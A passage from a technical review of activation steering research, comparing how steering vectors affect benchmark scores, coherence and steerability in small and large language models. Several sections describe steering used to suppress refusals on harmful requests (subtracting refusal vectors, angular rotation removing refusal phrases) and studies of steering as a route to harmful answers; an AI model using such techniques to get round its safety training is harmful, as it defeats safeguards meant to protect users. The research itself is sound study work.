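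The team also measured truthfulness under sycophancy steering, using two-option TruthfulQA questions. Adding the vector lowered the 7B model's score by 5 points and the 13B model's by 3, while subtracting it raised them by 1 and 2 points. The 13B model lost less and gained more, but the differences between the two models are only 1 or 2 points, and the researchers called the effects small.

### The same check on six models

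Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, repeated the capability check on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. (They are not the Li, Patel and colleagues who introduced ITI.) They mainly studied whether CAA makes models easier to trick into harmful answers, and wanted to rule out general damage as the explanation. They used vectors for myopic reward, opposition to LGBTQ rights and self-awareness, each at −1.5 and +1.5, so each steered range in the table covers six runs. Scores are percentages.

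| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |

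Li and colleagues describe performance as virtually unchanged, with the largest changes "typically below 5%". That is true of four models on MMLU, but Llama 2 7B Chat lost accuracy in all six runs, by 6 points on average and 8.5 at worst, and Qwen2.5 7B gained up to 12.3 points. A self-awareness vector is unlikely to explain so large a gain, and the model's unsteered score is 20 points below that of Qwen2.5 3B. More likely, the unsteered 7B model often gave answers in a form that the scoring software missed, and steering happened to change that form.

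Other entries also suggest problems with the tests. Gemma's MMLU score is identical in every run and below the 25% expected from guessing, so it can't be used to measure steering damage. All four Qwen models have the same TriviaQA score in all 24 steered runs, even though the same vectors changed their MMLU scores. Robustness to the nearest tenth of a point across four models is unlikely, though possible in principle. The scores would also be identical if steering was never applied to the TriviaQA answers.

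The remaining evidence is a comparison of MMLU scores in three Qwen sizes. The 3B model lost at most 0.1 points, the 14B model 3.2 and the 32B model 1.6. Both larger models lost more than the 3B model, but this doesn't establish that losses grow with size. Li and colleagues used the same multipliers in every model, so the 3B model may have kept its score because the vectors had little effect on it.

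Their safety tests provide some evidence about longer text. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, marked responses that made no logical sense or were unreadable. In 99.8% of the result files, it marked fewer than 5% of responses. CAA at these strengths therefore rarely produced gibberish, though a response can pass this test and still be clumsy, repetitive or unhelpful.

### Steering within a fixed budget

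In four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), Raj searched for the largest behavioural change within a permitted loss. For each of the seven original behaviours, he chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, then tried nine strengths from −2 to +2.

At each steering strength, he measured MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). A strength qualified only if the lower confidence bound on the change in score stayed within the permitted loss on every benchmark. He then retested the best qualifying strength on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases for each permitted loss.

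| Permitted loss | Cases with any usable steering | Cases that passed the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The usable range therefore widens sharply as the budget rises from 1 to 3 points, but very little after that. Under the tightest budget, the intended change in behaviour persisted in 23 of the 24 cases. Most failures were in capability, although some of these may be statistical noise. If steering changed the correctness of 8% of 1,500 answers, with as many improving as worsening, the lower bound on the change in accuracy would still fall below −1 point, and the setting would fail without any real loss. Raj acknowledges that the strict budget is sensitive to such noise.

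Averaged over the distinct settings he selected, the behavioural effect on new questions was about 17 points in Llama 2, 16 in Mistral, 9 in Llama 3.1 and 8 in Qwen2.5. Since CAA's effect within similar limits can differ twofold between models of nearly the same size, a twofold difference between one small model and one large model would be weak evidence that size was responsible.

In Llama 3.1, the benchmark closest to its limit was often MMLU, but in the other three models it was frequently HellaSwag. A researcher who checked only MMLU could have accepted settings that harmed those models' performance on other benchmarks.

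The settings chosen under the 3-point budget also hurt performance outside the three benchmarks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and by more where the relative strength was higher. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Each GSM8K score rests on only 64 questions, so 14 of the 56 individual drops are distinguishable from zero, but the average is more reliable. The average drop is plausible because the model has to write out several steps to solve these problems, and one bad step can spoil the answer.

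Under some settings, Llama 3.1 was still writing its open-ended answers when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, a failure that multiple-choice tests can't detect. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj subtracted the refusal vector and on 5 of 24 when he added the hallucination vector. He removed these prompts from the comparison before the judge model scored the answers, so the published ratings exclude some of the worst damage.

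### Prompting as the standard of comparison

Users can often get the same behaviour by asking for it, so a steering method needs to do better than a prompt to justify its drawbacks. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts that the model had to work into its answers. Their closest equivalent to CAA is DiffMean, which also adds a difference between average activations but computes it from full responses.

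The side-effect score is the average of eleven measures, including fluency, MMLU, mathematics, social bias and false refusals. A score of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their possible range. No activation steering method at either model size expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. This result barely depended on how the measures were weighted. In more than 99.8% of a million random weightings at each size, no competing method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects.

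The next table shows the 2B model's results on English prompts for 50 of the concepts. All three measures run from 0 to 2. A-PSR trains a steering direction for every layer and adjusts its strength token by token.

| Method | Concept expression gained | Relevance to the instruction lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

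DiffMean achieved a third of prompting's effect and reduced fluency far more. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, its loss of fluency rose to 0.58, more than a quarter of the scale, while its effect on concept expression stayed the same. These numbers depend on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. In an earlier validation that Yang and colleagues cite, those ratings correlated with human ones at 0.58, about as well as the human raters agreed with each other.

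A-PSR allows a rough comparison between model sizes. Over all 500 concepts, it raised concept expression by 1.20 in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The gains are nearly equal, and the side effects per unit of gain are about the same. The mismatch in relative depth at layer 20 doesn't apply, because A-PSR acts on every layer. The larger model therefore shows no advantage, although a weak 2B model may have had less accuracy to lose on the harder benchmarks.

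Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. The 2023 MMLU scores look similar, with small gains from adding most vectors and losses from subtracting them. This similarity makes it somewhat less likely that the 2023 pattern was noise.

### When MMLU holds and coherence falls

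A steered model can keep its MMLU score while its writing deteriorates badly, so reports of unchanged benchmarks and reports of broken text don't necessarily conflict. The reports differ partly because of steering strength. The 2023 check used a multiplier of 1, after the researchers had seen text degrade at larger multipliers. Someone who raises the strength until a behaviour is obvious in open-ended answers may go well beyond the range in which anyone has measured MMLU.

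The behaviour being steered also matters. CAA's original vectors mostly shift a choice the model already faces, such as whether to agree with the user or comply with a request. Yang and colleagues instead pushed models to mention a concept even when it was irrelevant to the question. Adding marine biology to an answer about tax returns, for example, will make the answer less relevant however carefully the model is steered. In their tests, relevance fell somewhat even when models were prompted to mention the concept.

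Averaging across measures can hide the same split. If steering cut fluency by half its range and left the other ten measures unchanged, the combined side-effect score would be 0.045, less than half of A-PSR's score on either model.

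## Small and large models steered by the same method

A few teams have steered a small and a large model with the same method and run the same tests on both, which avoids many of the differences that make separate studies hard to compare. In most of these experiments, the larger model's writing stayed more coherent at a given steering strength. Exam results are less consistent, and for Llama 3 the model size that lost less coherence lost more accuracy on MMLU. No team adjusted the strength to change both models' behaviour equally, so the loss of capability and coherence for an equal change in behaviour can only be estimated from published averages.

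### Text quality at equal raw strength

Hao and colleagues applied CAA to the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's 2024 chat models. They made vectors for traits such as honesty and power-seeking from two-option questions that Anthropic had generated with language models. They steered one layer at a time and kept the most effective, which was layer 15 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B. They then varied the strength only between −10 and +10, because stronger steering in either direction produced gibberish.

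On new questions from the same collection, adding the vectors made the models choose the matching answer more often at strengths between 0 and +2 for the 8B model and between 0 and +6 for the 70B model. At higher strengths, both models chose the matching answer less often than without steering. Plotted against strength, the 70B curve looks like the 8B curve stretched sideways, with a peak of the same height.

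The 70B model's curve could be stretched simply because its activations are longer relative to its steering vectors. If that ratio were three times the 8B model's, a strength of 6 in the 70B model would be the same relative push as a strength of 2 in the 8B model, and the two models would be equally resistant to steering. Hao and colleagues leave the ratio to future work. The curves do show that the 70B model's wider range did not come with a weaker maximum effect.

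To test ordinary answers, Hao and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 write 540 questions that resemble user requests. Half ask for a choice between two options and half are open-ended. Llama 3 70B Instruct rated each steered answer for the target behaviour and for coherence. As the steering grew stronger, the 8B model's coherence fell much faster than the 70B model's on both kinds of question. The researchers conclude that larger models are more resistant to degradation, and suggest that these models learn more robust representations that work better on unfamiliar inputs.

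On these 540 questions, however, steering had no clear effect on behaviour at either size, so the ratings can't be used to compare the damage per unit of effect. The judge is also the same model as the larger of the two being steered. If it rates its own style as more coherent, the steered 70B model would score higher for as long as its answers resembled its usual writing. Hao and colleagues did not check the ratings against human ones. Judge bias can't explain the wider useful range, though, because the two-option questions needed no judge.

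Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, reached the same conclusion after testing many more model sizes. They used 13 models: Llama 3 from 1B to 70B, Qwen 3 from 0.6B to 32B and Gemma 3 from 1B to 27B. They steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of the models' summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, at raw strengths from −5 to +5. Their quality measures included perplexity, repetition and similarity to reference summaries.

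Steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially damaged summaries from every model. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the source, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the behaviour. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly degraded smaller ones.

Braun and colleagues also report that steering controlled the larger models' summaries more strongly. If both findings hold at the same raw strength, larger models must also lose less quality at equal effect, because a small model would need stronger steering to match them. No other experiment has produced a result this favourable to large models. But Braun and colleagues state it in the body of the paper without giving scores for each size, and the quality curves printed there for steering alone come from Llama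 8B. They also chose layers by rule of thumb instead of searching for the best one in each model, so they may have steered the smaller models at worse layers.

The same experiments give a reason not to steer large models, even if steering does them little harm. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, but prompting improved more with scale. In large models the two gave about equal control, and prompting had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries.

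### The MMLU scores that point the other way

Hao and colleagues also tested both Llama 3 models on MMLU at strength +2, using vectors computed from 1 to 89 pairs. The table gives the average change from the unsteered score for seven of the ten pair counts.

| Pairs used to make the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
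| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Hao and colleagues label these numbers "degradation", but a minus sign must mean a loss. They write that 89 pairs worked best for the 8B model and 55 for the 70B, and the results for those pair counts are the highest in their columns. Also, if minus signs meant gains, a 60% gain would take any score above 62.5% past 100%. With 89 pairs, the 8B model gained 3.7% and the 70B model lost 8.4%. The 70B model did worse than the 8B model at all ten vector sizes.

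Converting these changes into percentage points requires the starting scores. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, measured 62.9% for the 8B version of Llama 3.1, the release after Llama 3, and 79.1% for the 70B version. If the Llama 3 models started near those scores, the 89-pair vectors added about 2 points at 8B and removed about 7 at 70B, while the one-pair vectors removed about 19 at 8B and 47 at 70B.

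Hao and colleagues used MMLU's development split, which has 285 questions, five per subject. If steering changed a tenth of a model's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about 1.9 points. The 8B model's gain could easily be noise, but the 70B model's loss is more than three times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

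The result is harder to explain because a strength of +2 is at the end of the 8B model's useful range but only a third of the way through the 70B model's. If the 70B model has a wider range because each unit of strength affects it less, it should have lost less on MMLU. A biased judge can't explain the MMLU scores, since MMLU has an answer key. At most, it would have exaggerated the 70B model's coherence advantage.

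The answer letters in CAA pairs may partly explain the low MMLU score. A vector from a single pair still contains the difference between the pair's two letters, so adding it pushes the model towards one of them, whatever the question. MMLU answers are also letters, and a model that always gave the same one would score about 25%. The 70B model with a one-pair vector scores about 32%, estimated from the figures above.

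Averaging over more pairs removes most of the letter difference. It also shortens the vector, because other accidental differences cancel too, so strength +2 is a weaker push with 89 pairs than with one. Both effects fit the shrinking losses down the table, but neither explains why the larger model loses more. It would be easy to count how often each steered model chose A, B, C and D, which would show whether letters are involved.

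The claim that larger models are more resistant fits Hao and colleagues' coherence ratings but not their only test of capability. They also measured perplexity under steering for these traits, but only on the 8B model, so those measurements can't resolve the disagreement.

### Cost per unit of behaviour

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports enough numbers to relate the damage to the change in behaviour. It tests Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a description such as "be funny" into a set of changes to a model's activations. Auto Steer uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The tool generates texts that do and don't show the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and selects a new value for each,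 so it steers along several directions at once.

The team tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with 14 behaviours, including being concise, empathetic, authoritative and misleading. Each model answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, so steering could disrupt the text at any point over hundreds of tokens. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

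| Model and measure | Control | Prompting | Auto Steer | Auto Steer and prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer damaged both models badly, but it damaged the 8B model more. The size of the difference depends on how it is calculated. Each row below compares Auto Steer with the control condition, and the second row assumes that guessing yields a score of 25%.

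| Cost of Auto Steer | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | 17.8 points | 12.1 points |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 46% | 20% |
| Accuracy lost per point of behaviour gained | 32 points | 25 points |
| Coherence lost per point of behaviour gained | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |

The 8B model lost almost half of its above-chance accuracy, more than twice the share that the 70B model lost. But the 70B model's behaviour also changed less, by 0.48 points compared with 0.56. For each point of change, the 70B model still has a modest advantage in accuracy and a larger one in coherence.

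Dividing accuracy loss by the change in behaviour assumes that the two grow in proportion, which favours whichever model was steered less. If the loss instead grew with the square of the change, steering the 70B model as far as the 8B model would lower its accuracy by about 16 points, close to the 8B model's 17.8. Sprejer and colleagues tested only Goodfire's default strength, and they say this could explain the difference between the two models. With several strengths per model, one could read the loss at equal behaviour change off a curve instead of guessing the curve's shape.

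The ratio also reverses when Auto Steer is combined with a prompt. Compared with control, the 8B model lost about 10 points of accuracy per point of behaviour change, and the 70B model lost about 27. The 70B model lost less accuracy in absolute terms, but its behaviour changed by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.08 for the 8B model. Neither ratio should be attributed to model size alone, since adding one sentence to the prompt changes which model loses less accuracy per point of behaviour change.

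Prompting raised the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02 points, although large chat models usually follow a request to be funny or concise. This is partly because MMLU questions already elicit some of the behaviours. For example, both models scored 4.9 for professionalism without steering, which left almost no room for improvement.

Accuracy under some behaviours was also far below the average over all 14. Under "motivational" steering, the 70B model's accuracy was 36.3%, which is about 49 points below its control average and not far above guessing. This behaviour alone accounts for more than a quarter of the model's average loss. Under "educational" steering, the 70B model scored 62.0%, while the 8B model fell to 24.7%, no better than guessing. The 8B model also fell to about 33% when Auto Steer made it emotional or humorous, but it stayed above 60% when the target was to be concise,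 diplomatic or persuasive. Evidently, a bad choice of features can cause large losses even in a larger model.

Some of the lost accuracy is due to lost coherence. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model never produced it in the required format, and these failures were closely associated with incoherent text. In both models, answers with coherence ratings near 1 were right only 30 to 35% of the time, while those rated 5 were right 70 to 90% of the time. A steered model might still contain the knowledge needed to answer a question but fail to write coherently enough to reach the answer.

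### Strength scaled to the activations

Yu and colleagues accounted for unequal activation lengths. They studied moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and made a steering vector for each. Before steering, they ran every model on 10,000 web documents and measured the average activation length at each layer. They then used those averages to steer every model at the same relative strengths.

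Yu and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 MMLU questions to check for general damage, using relative steering strengths from −0.4 to +0.4. These are the results for models that come in more than one size. "Base" models have had no post-training.

| Model | Unsteered score | Change at −0.4 | Change at +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.9% | −2.85 points | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 79.1% | −0.15 | +0.40 |
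| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 70.4% | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 75.2% | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 81.0% | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 68.9% | −5.20 | −1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Base | 76.7% | −1.25 | −0.80 |

Among the Llama models and the Qwen base models, the larger ones lost less capability, mainly when the researchers subtracted the steering vector. None of the three Qwen chat models showed an appreciable loss. If steering changed just 1% of the answers, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, so differences of about that size between the three chat models are not meaningful.

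Post-training mattered at least as much as size. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B lost 5.2 points, while the chat version lost none. Yu and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern in which chat models are more robust, perhaps because they store information more redundantly. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. With both versions steered at layer 14, the chat version lost 2.85 points at −0.4 and the base version lost 0.65.

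The choice of layer may explain some of the Qwen results. Yu and colleagues steered each model at the layer where the vectors had the strongest reliable effect on its answers to a moral questionnaire. This was layer 3 of 28 in the 7B chat model, layer 15 of 48 in the 14B and layer 32 of 64 in the 32B. The base version of the 7B model, which lost so much, was steered at layer 18.

The steering in this test was also very light. Yu and colleagues changed the activation of only the last token of each question, at one layer, and immediately recorded which answer letter the model preferred. The activations of all earlier tokens were unchanged, so later layers could still use them. The 70B model's score barely moved, so it can still recall facts under this steering, but that is weak evidence about a model steered the same way at every token of a long answer.

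The type of vector made a difference too. For a few models, Yu and colleagues replaced the usual vector with a combination of ten sparse-autoencoder features. At a relative strength of 0.2, this cost Llama 3.1 8B Instruct about 3.4 points in either direction, while the usual vector had cost it 0.6 or less. The gap is larger than the one between the 8B and 70B models at twice that strength. (One model in the original set of 11, the chat version of Qwen3 30B, started at 26.5%, so its scores can't reveal any damage.)

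### Rotating activations instead of lengthening them

*Angular Steering* also avoids the problem of length, by rotating activations instead of adding to them. The rotation happens within a plane in activation space. One axis of the plane is the direction associated with refusal, and the other comes from how that direction varies between layers. The method turns the part of each activation that lies in the plane to a chosen angle, leaving its length and everything outside the plane unchanged. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point towards refusal.

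The experiments cover six chat models from 3B to 14B, each steered at 36 angles. With the adaptive version, accuracy on small samples from six benchmarks mostly stayed near the unsteered level or rose above it. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, which lost accuracy on all six benchmarks at angles between 160° and 280°. Some of its loss on arithmetic came from correct answers in the wrong format.

Without the adaptive restriction, the 7B to 14B models wrote coherent text at every rotation angle, while the two 3B models were often incoherent over a wide range of angles. Llama 3.2 3B answered English requests with refusals in various languages, and Qwen2.5 3B's refusals were mostly in Chinese. The researchers suspect that small models pack more unrelated features into the plane, so that rotating it disturbs them all.

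The perplexity results are less clear-cut. The researchers also rotated each activation within the plane it forms with the refusal direction, the same plane in which ordinary vector addition moves it. An unsteered copy of the model then scored the text.

| Model | Perplexity, unsteered | Highest perplexity at any angle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2 | 13.0 |
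| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 62.2 |

In Qwen, peak perplexity falls steadily with size, but in Llama the larger model's peak is almost twice the smaller one's. The order in Qwen changes in the researchers' own plane, where the 14B model has the highest peak of the three, at 6.0. The peak is a fragile statistic because it reflects only the worst of 36 angles, and this kind of perplexity can miss repetitive text. It would be hard to draw a general rule about size from these numbers.

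At the best angle for each of the six models, the adaptive method removed all the standard refusal phrases from answers to harmful requests. Perplexity at those angles would have allowed a comparison of how much coherence each model lost for nearly the same effect, but the published summary gives only averages and extremes over the whole circle.

### The comparisons side by side

The larger model usually does better when researchers steer both models at the same raw strength and judge the text they produce. Its advantage is smaller or absent in the comparisons that come closest to matching the effect of steering. These include two from earlier work, in which Wang and colleagues steered LLaMA models towards truthfulness and Yang and colleagues steered Gemma models towards particular concepts. Neither shows that the larger models degraded less. The table includes both, along with the MMLU check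 by Li, Fastowski and colleagues on three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Study | Models | Strength scale | Measure | Which size did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Raw | Useful range, judged coherence | Larger |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Raw (+2) | MMLU | Smaller |
| Braun and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, 0.6B to 70B | Raw | Quality of summaries | Larger |
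| Li, Fastowski and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B, 14B and 32B | Raw | MMLU | Smaller, by up to 3 points |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Tool's default | MMLU with written reasoning, judged coherence | Larger; accuracy per unit of behaviour reverses when a prompt is added |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B and 70B | Relative | MMLU | Larger |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B, 14B and 32B | Relative | MMLU | No clear difference |
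| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Base, 7B and 14B | Relative | MMLU | Larger |
| *Angular Steering* | Qwen2.5, 3B, 7B and 14B | Angle | Peak perplexity in the plane of vector addition | Larger |
| *Angular Steering* | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | Angle | Peak perplexity in the plane of vector addition | Smaller |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA, 7B to 65B | Roughly equal effect | Informative answers | Smallest, but no steady trend |
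| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Roughly equal effect | Average of eleven side effects | No clear difference |

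## Whether larger models respond less to steering and recover from it

A large model can keep writing well under steering because the vector barely changes its behaviour. The later layers may dilute the vector, or the model may begin to follow it and then return to the user's question. This weaker effect might explain some of why larger models stay more coherent at equal raw strength, but that coherence would not help anyone who wants to change the behaviour.

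### Refusal vectors in three sizes of Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2. They steered the models' refusal of dangerous requests and tested the effect with questions that offered two answers, one refusing and one complying. They made a vector for every layer, added or subtracted vectors at one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the refusing answer changed. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers. Subtracting the vector had more effect than adding it in all three models, perhaps because post-training had already pushed the models most of the way towards refusal.

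The peak effect was smaller in the larger models. Ali and colleagues summarise the decline with a curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. If y is the change in the share of answers that are refusals, steering changed that share by about 21 percentage points in the 7B model and by 8 or 9 in the other two. Nearly all of the drop occurs between 7B and 13B, with only about one point between 13B and 70B, a fivefold increase in size.

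Three models are too few to establish a scaling law of this form. The formula has three adjustable numbers (0.081, 2.4 and 0.42), so it can pass exactly through almost any three falling values, and testing it would take a fourth model. It would have fitted 0.21, 0.19 and 0.08 just as well, although most of that fall comes after 13B. It also gives 1.66 for a 1B model, an impossible change of 166 points. The results support only the claim that the effect was larger in one model than in two others, for one behaviour in one model family.

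Even that difference may come from how the vectors were scaled. Ali and colleagues rescaled them to the average length of the steering vectors, not to the length of each model's activations, so the relative strength of steering could have differed between model sizes. Wu and colleagues note of the Llama 2 result that unscaled strengths can produce an apparent decline with size as easily as an apparent rise.

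Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it, but their results fit this explanation poorly. At 40% of the depth, about 19 layers remain in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. The vector's effect falls by 12 points from the 7B model to the 13B, with five more layers remaining, but by only one point from the 13B to the 70B, with 24 more. The experiment didn't test capability or coherence, so it can't show how much steering reduced either one at any model size.

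### Steerability in other model families

Qwen3 models showed the opposite trend. Wu and colleagues steered five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, towards concepts such as Paris. With raw vectors and a fixed layer and strength, steering raised the probability of the target word more in each larger model.

They then scaled the steering strength to the activations, chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words for the target concept relative to a control such as Tokyo. Steering worked at every model size, but the trend with size was no longer distinguishable from zero, with an estimated slope of +0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). This interval is consistent with a moderate increase in steering's effect as models grow, but with only a very small decrease.

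Wu and colleagues also found clear effects in all five of their models between 24B and 72B. The same log-probability difference grew by 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B, 7.1 in Qwen2.5 72B and 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B. Steering clearly still worked at 70B, but the ranking of these models is weak evidence about the effect of size, because they come from different families and Wu and colleagues searched more coarsely for their best settings.

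Among smaller models, Billa (2026) found in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that steering had more effect as size increased. He steered five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, towards particular one-token answers. The average gain in the target's probability rose from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, but levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters.

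Billa also suggests why size might help. He applied each model's output stage, which converts activations into token probabilities, to its intermediate layers and measured how often the right answer already ranked first. The concepts that scored well were also the ones that steering could change. The average score across concepts roughly doubled between the smallest and largest Pythia models, so a vector in the larger model more often lined up with something the output stage could use. The largest Pythia model he tested is smaller than the smallest Llama 2 model, so his result doesn't directly contradict a decline above 7B.

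Pushing a model towards a false answer is a harder test, because the vector has to overcome what the model has learned. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested this on 150 factual questions, counting how often each model gave the particular wrong answer the vector was meant to produce. They then fine-tuned the models to report when someone had injected a vector, and repeated the test. The percentages are averages over six steering strengths.

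| Model | Targeted wrong answer, original model | After training to detect steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |

Qwen2.5 32B was harder to mislead than three of the smaller models but easier to mislead than Gemma 2 9B. It differed from Qwen2.5 7B by only 3 points.

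The first column needs to be read alongside the second. At the highest strength, 55% of the original 32B model's answers were incoherent, and incoherent answers seldom contain the targeted mistake, so the test counts them as resistance. After the extra training, the models stayed fluent at the same strengths and gave the targeted wrong answer more often. A low response to steering can therefore mean either that the model resisted the vector or that its output became incoherent. The training also shows that a model can detect steering without being able to resist it.

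*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey, testing related methods on up to 36 models from 1.5B to 70B parameters. Two of the methods condense examples of a task, such as giving antonyms or translating words, into a vector and insert it into a model that has seen no examples. Success varied widely across both model families and sizes. The survey didn't test CAA, so its results bear on CAA only indirectly, but they are a good reason to distrust any trend drawn from one family.

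### Recovery in the middle of an answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models steered off topic can return to the question while steering is still active. They asked 38 practical questions, such as how to add fractions or organise a closet, and boosted one irrelevant sparse-autoencoder feature at every token of the answer. In one run, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

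The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average first-attempt score of 30, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers. All the models therefore started from roughly the same amount of damage, which makes the comparison fairer than using equal raw strength. The judge counted a second attempt only if the model explicitly started again.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 restarted in at most 1.2% and improved in fewer than 1%. Recovery was rare even in the 70B model. None of the models restarted in 7,892 unsteered answers, so the restarts depend on steering. Steering the 70B model with vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave almost the same recovery rate, 3.6%, so the effect is not specific to sparse autoencoders.

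Size is only one possible reason for the 70B model's lead. Gemma 2 27B is three times as large as Gemma 2 9B, but its recovery rate, like those of the other small models, was at most 1%. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the 70B model at an earlier point, 41% of the way through its layers compared with 59% for the 8B model, after finding that recoveries were clearer there. Steering earlier leaves a model more layers in which to correct for it. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of scale, architecture and training.

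To find out what triggers a restart, they copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers and had the same model continue them with steering switched off. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering left on, it restarted in only 2 to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

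It is less clear how the model then stays on topic with the vector still active. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 successful recoveries and compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance scale. Steered text scored 8.7 with nothing on-topic before it, 30.4 after a clean, relevant passage, and 54.5 when it was the model's own text after a correction. They conclude that relevant context explains about half of the improvement and that the wording of the correction, or some internal mechanism, may explain the rest. But an answer entered the sample only if its later attempt had already scored better, which favours the corrected text and may account for some of the unexplained half.

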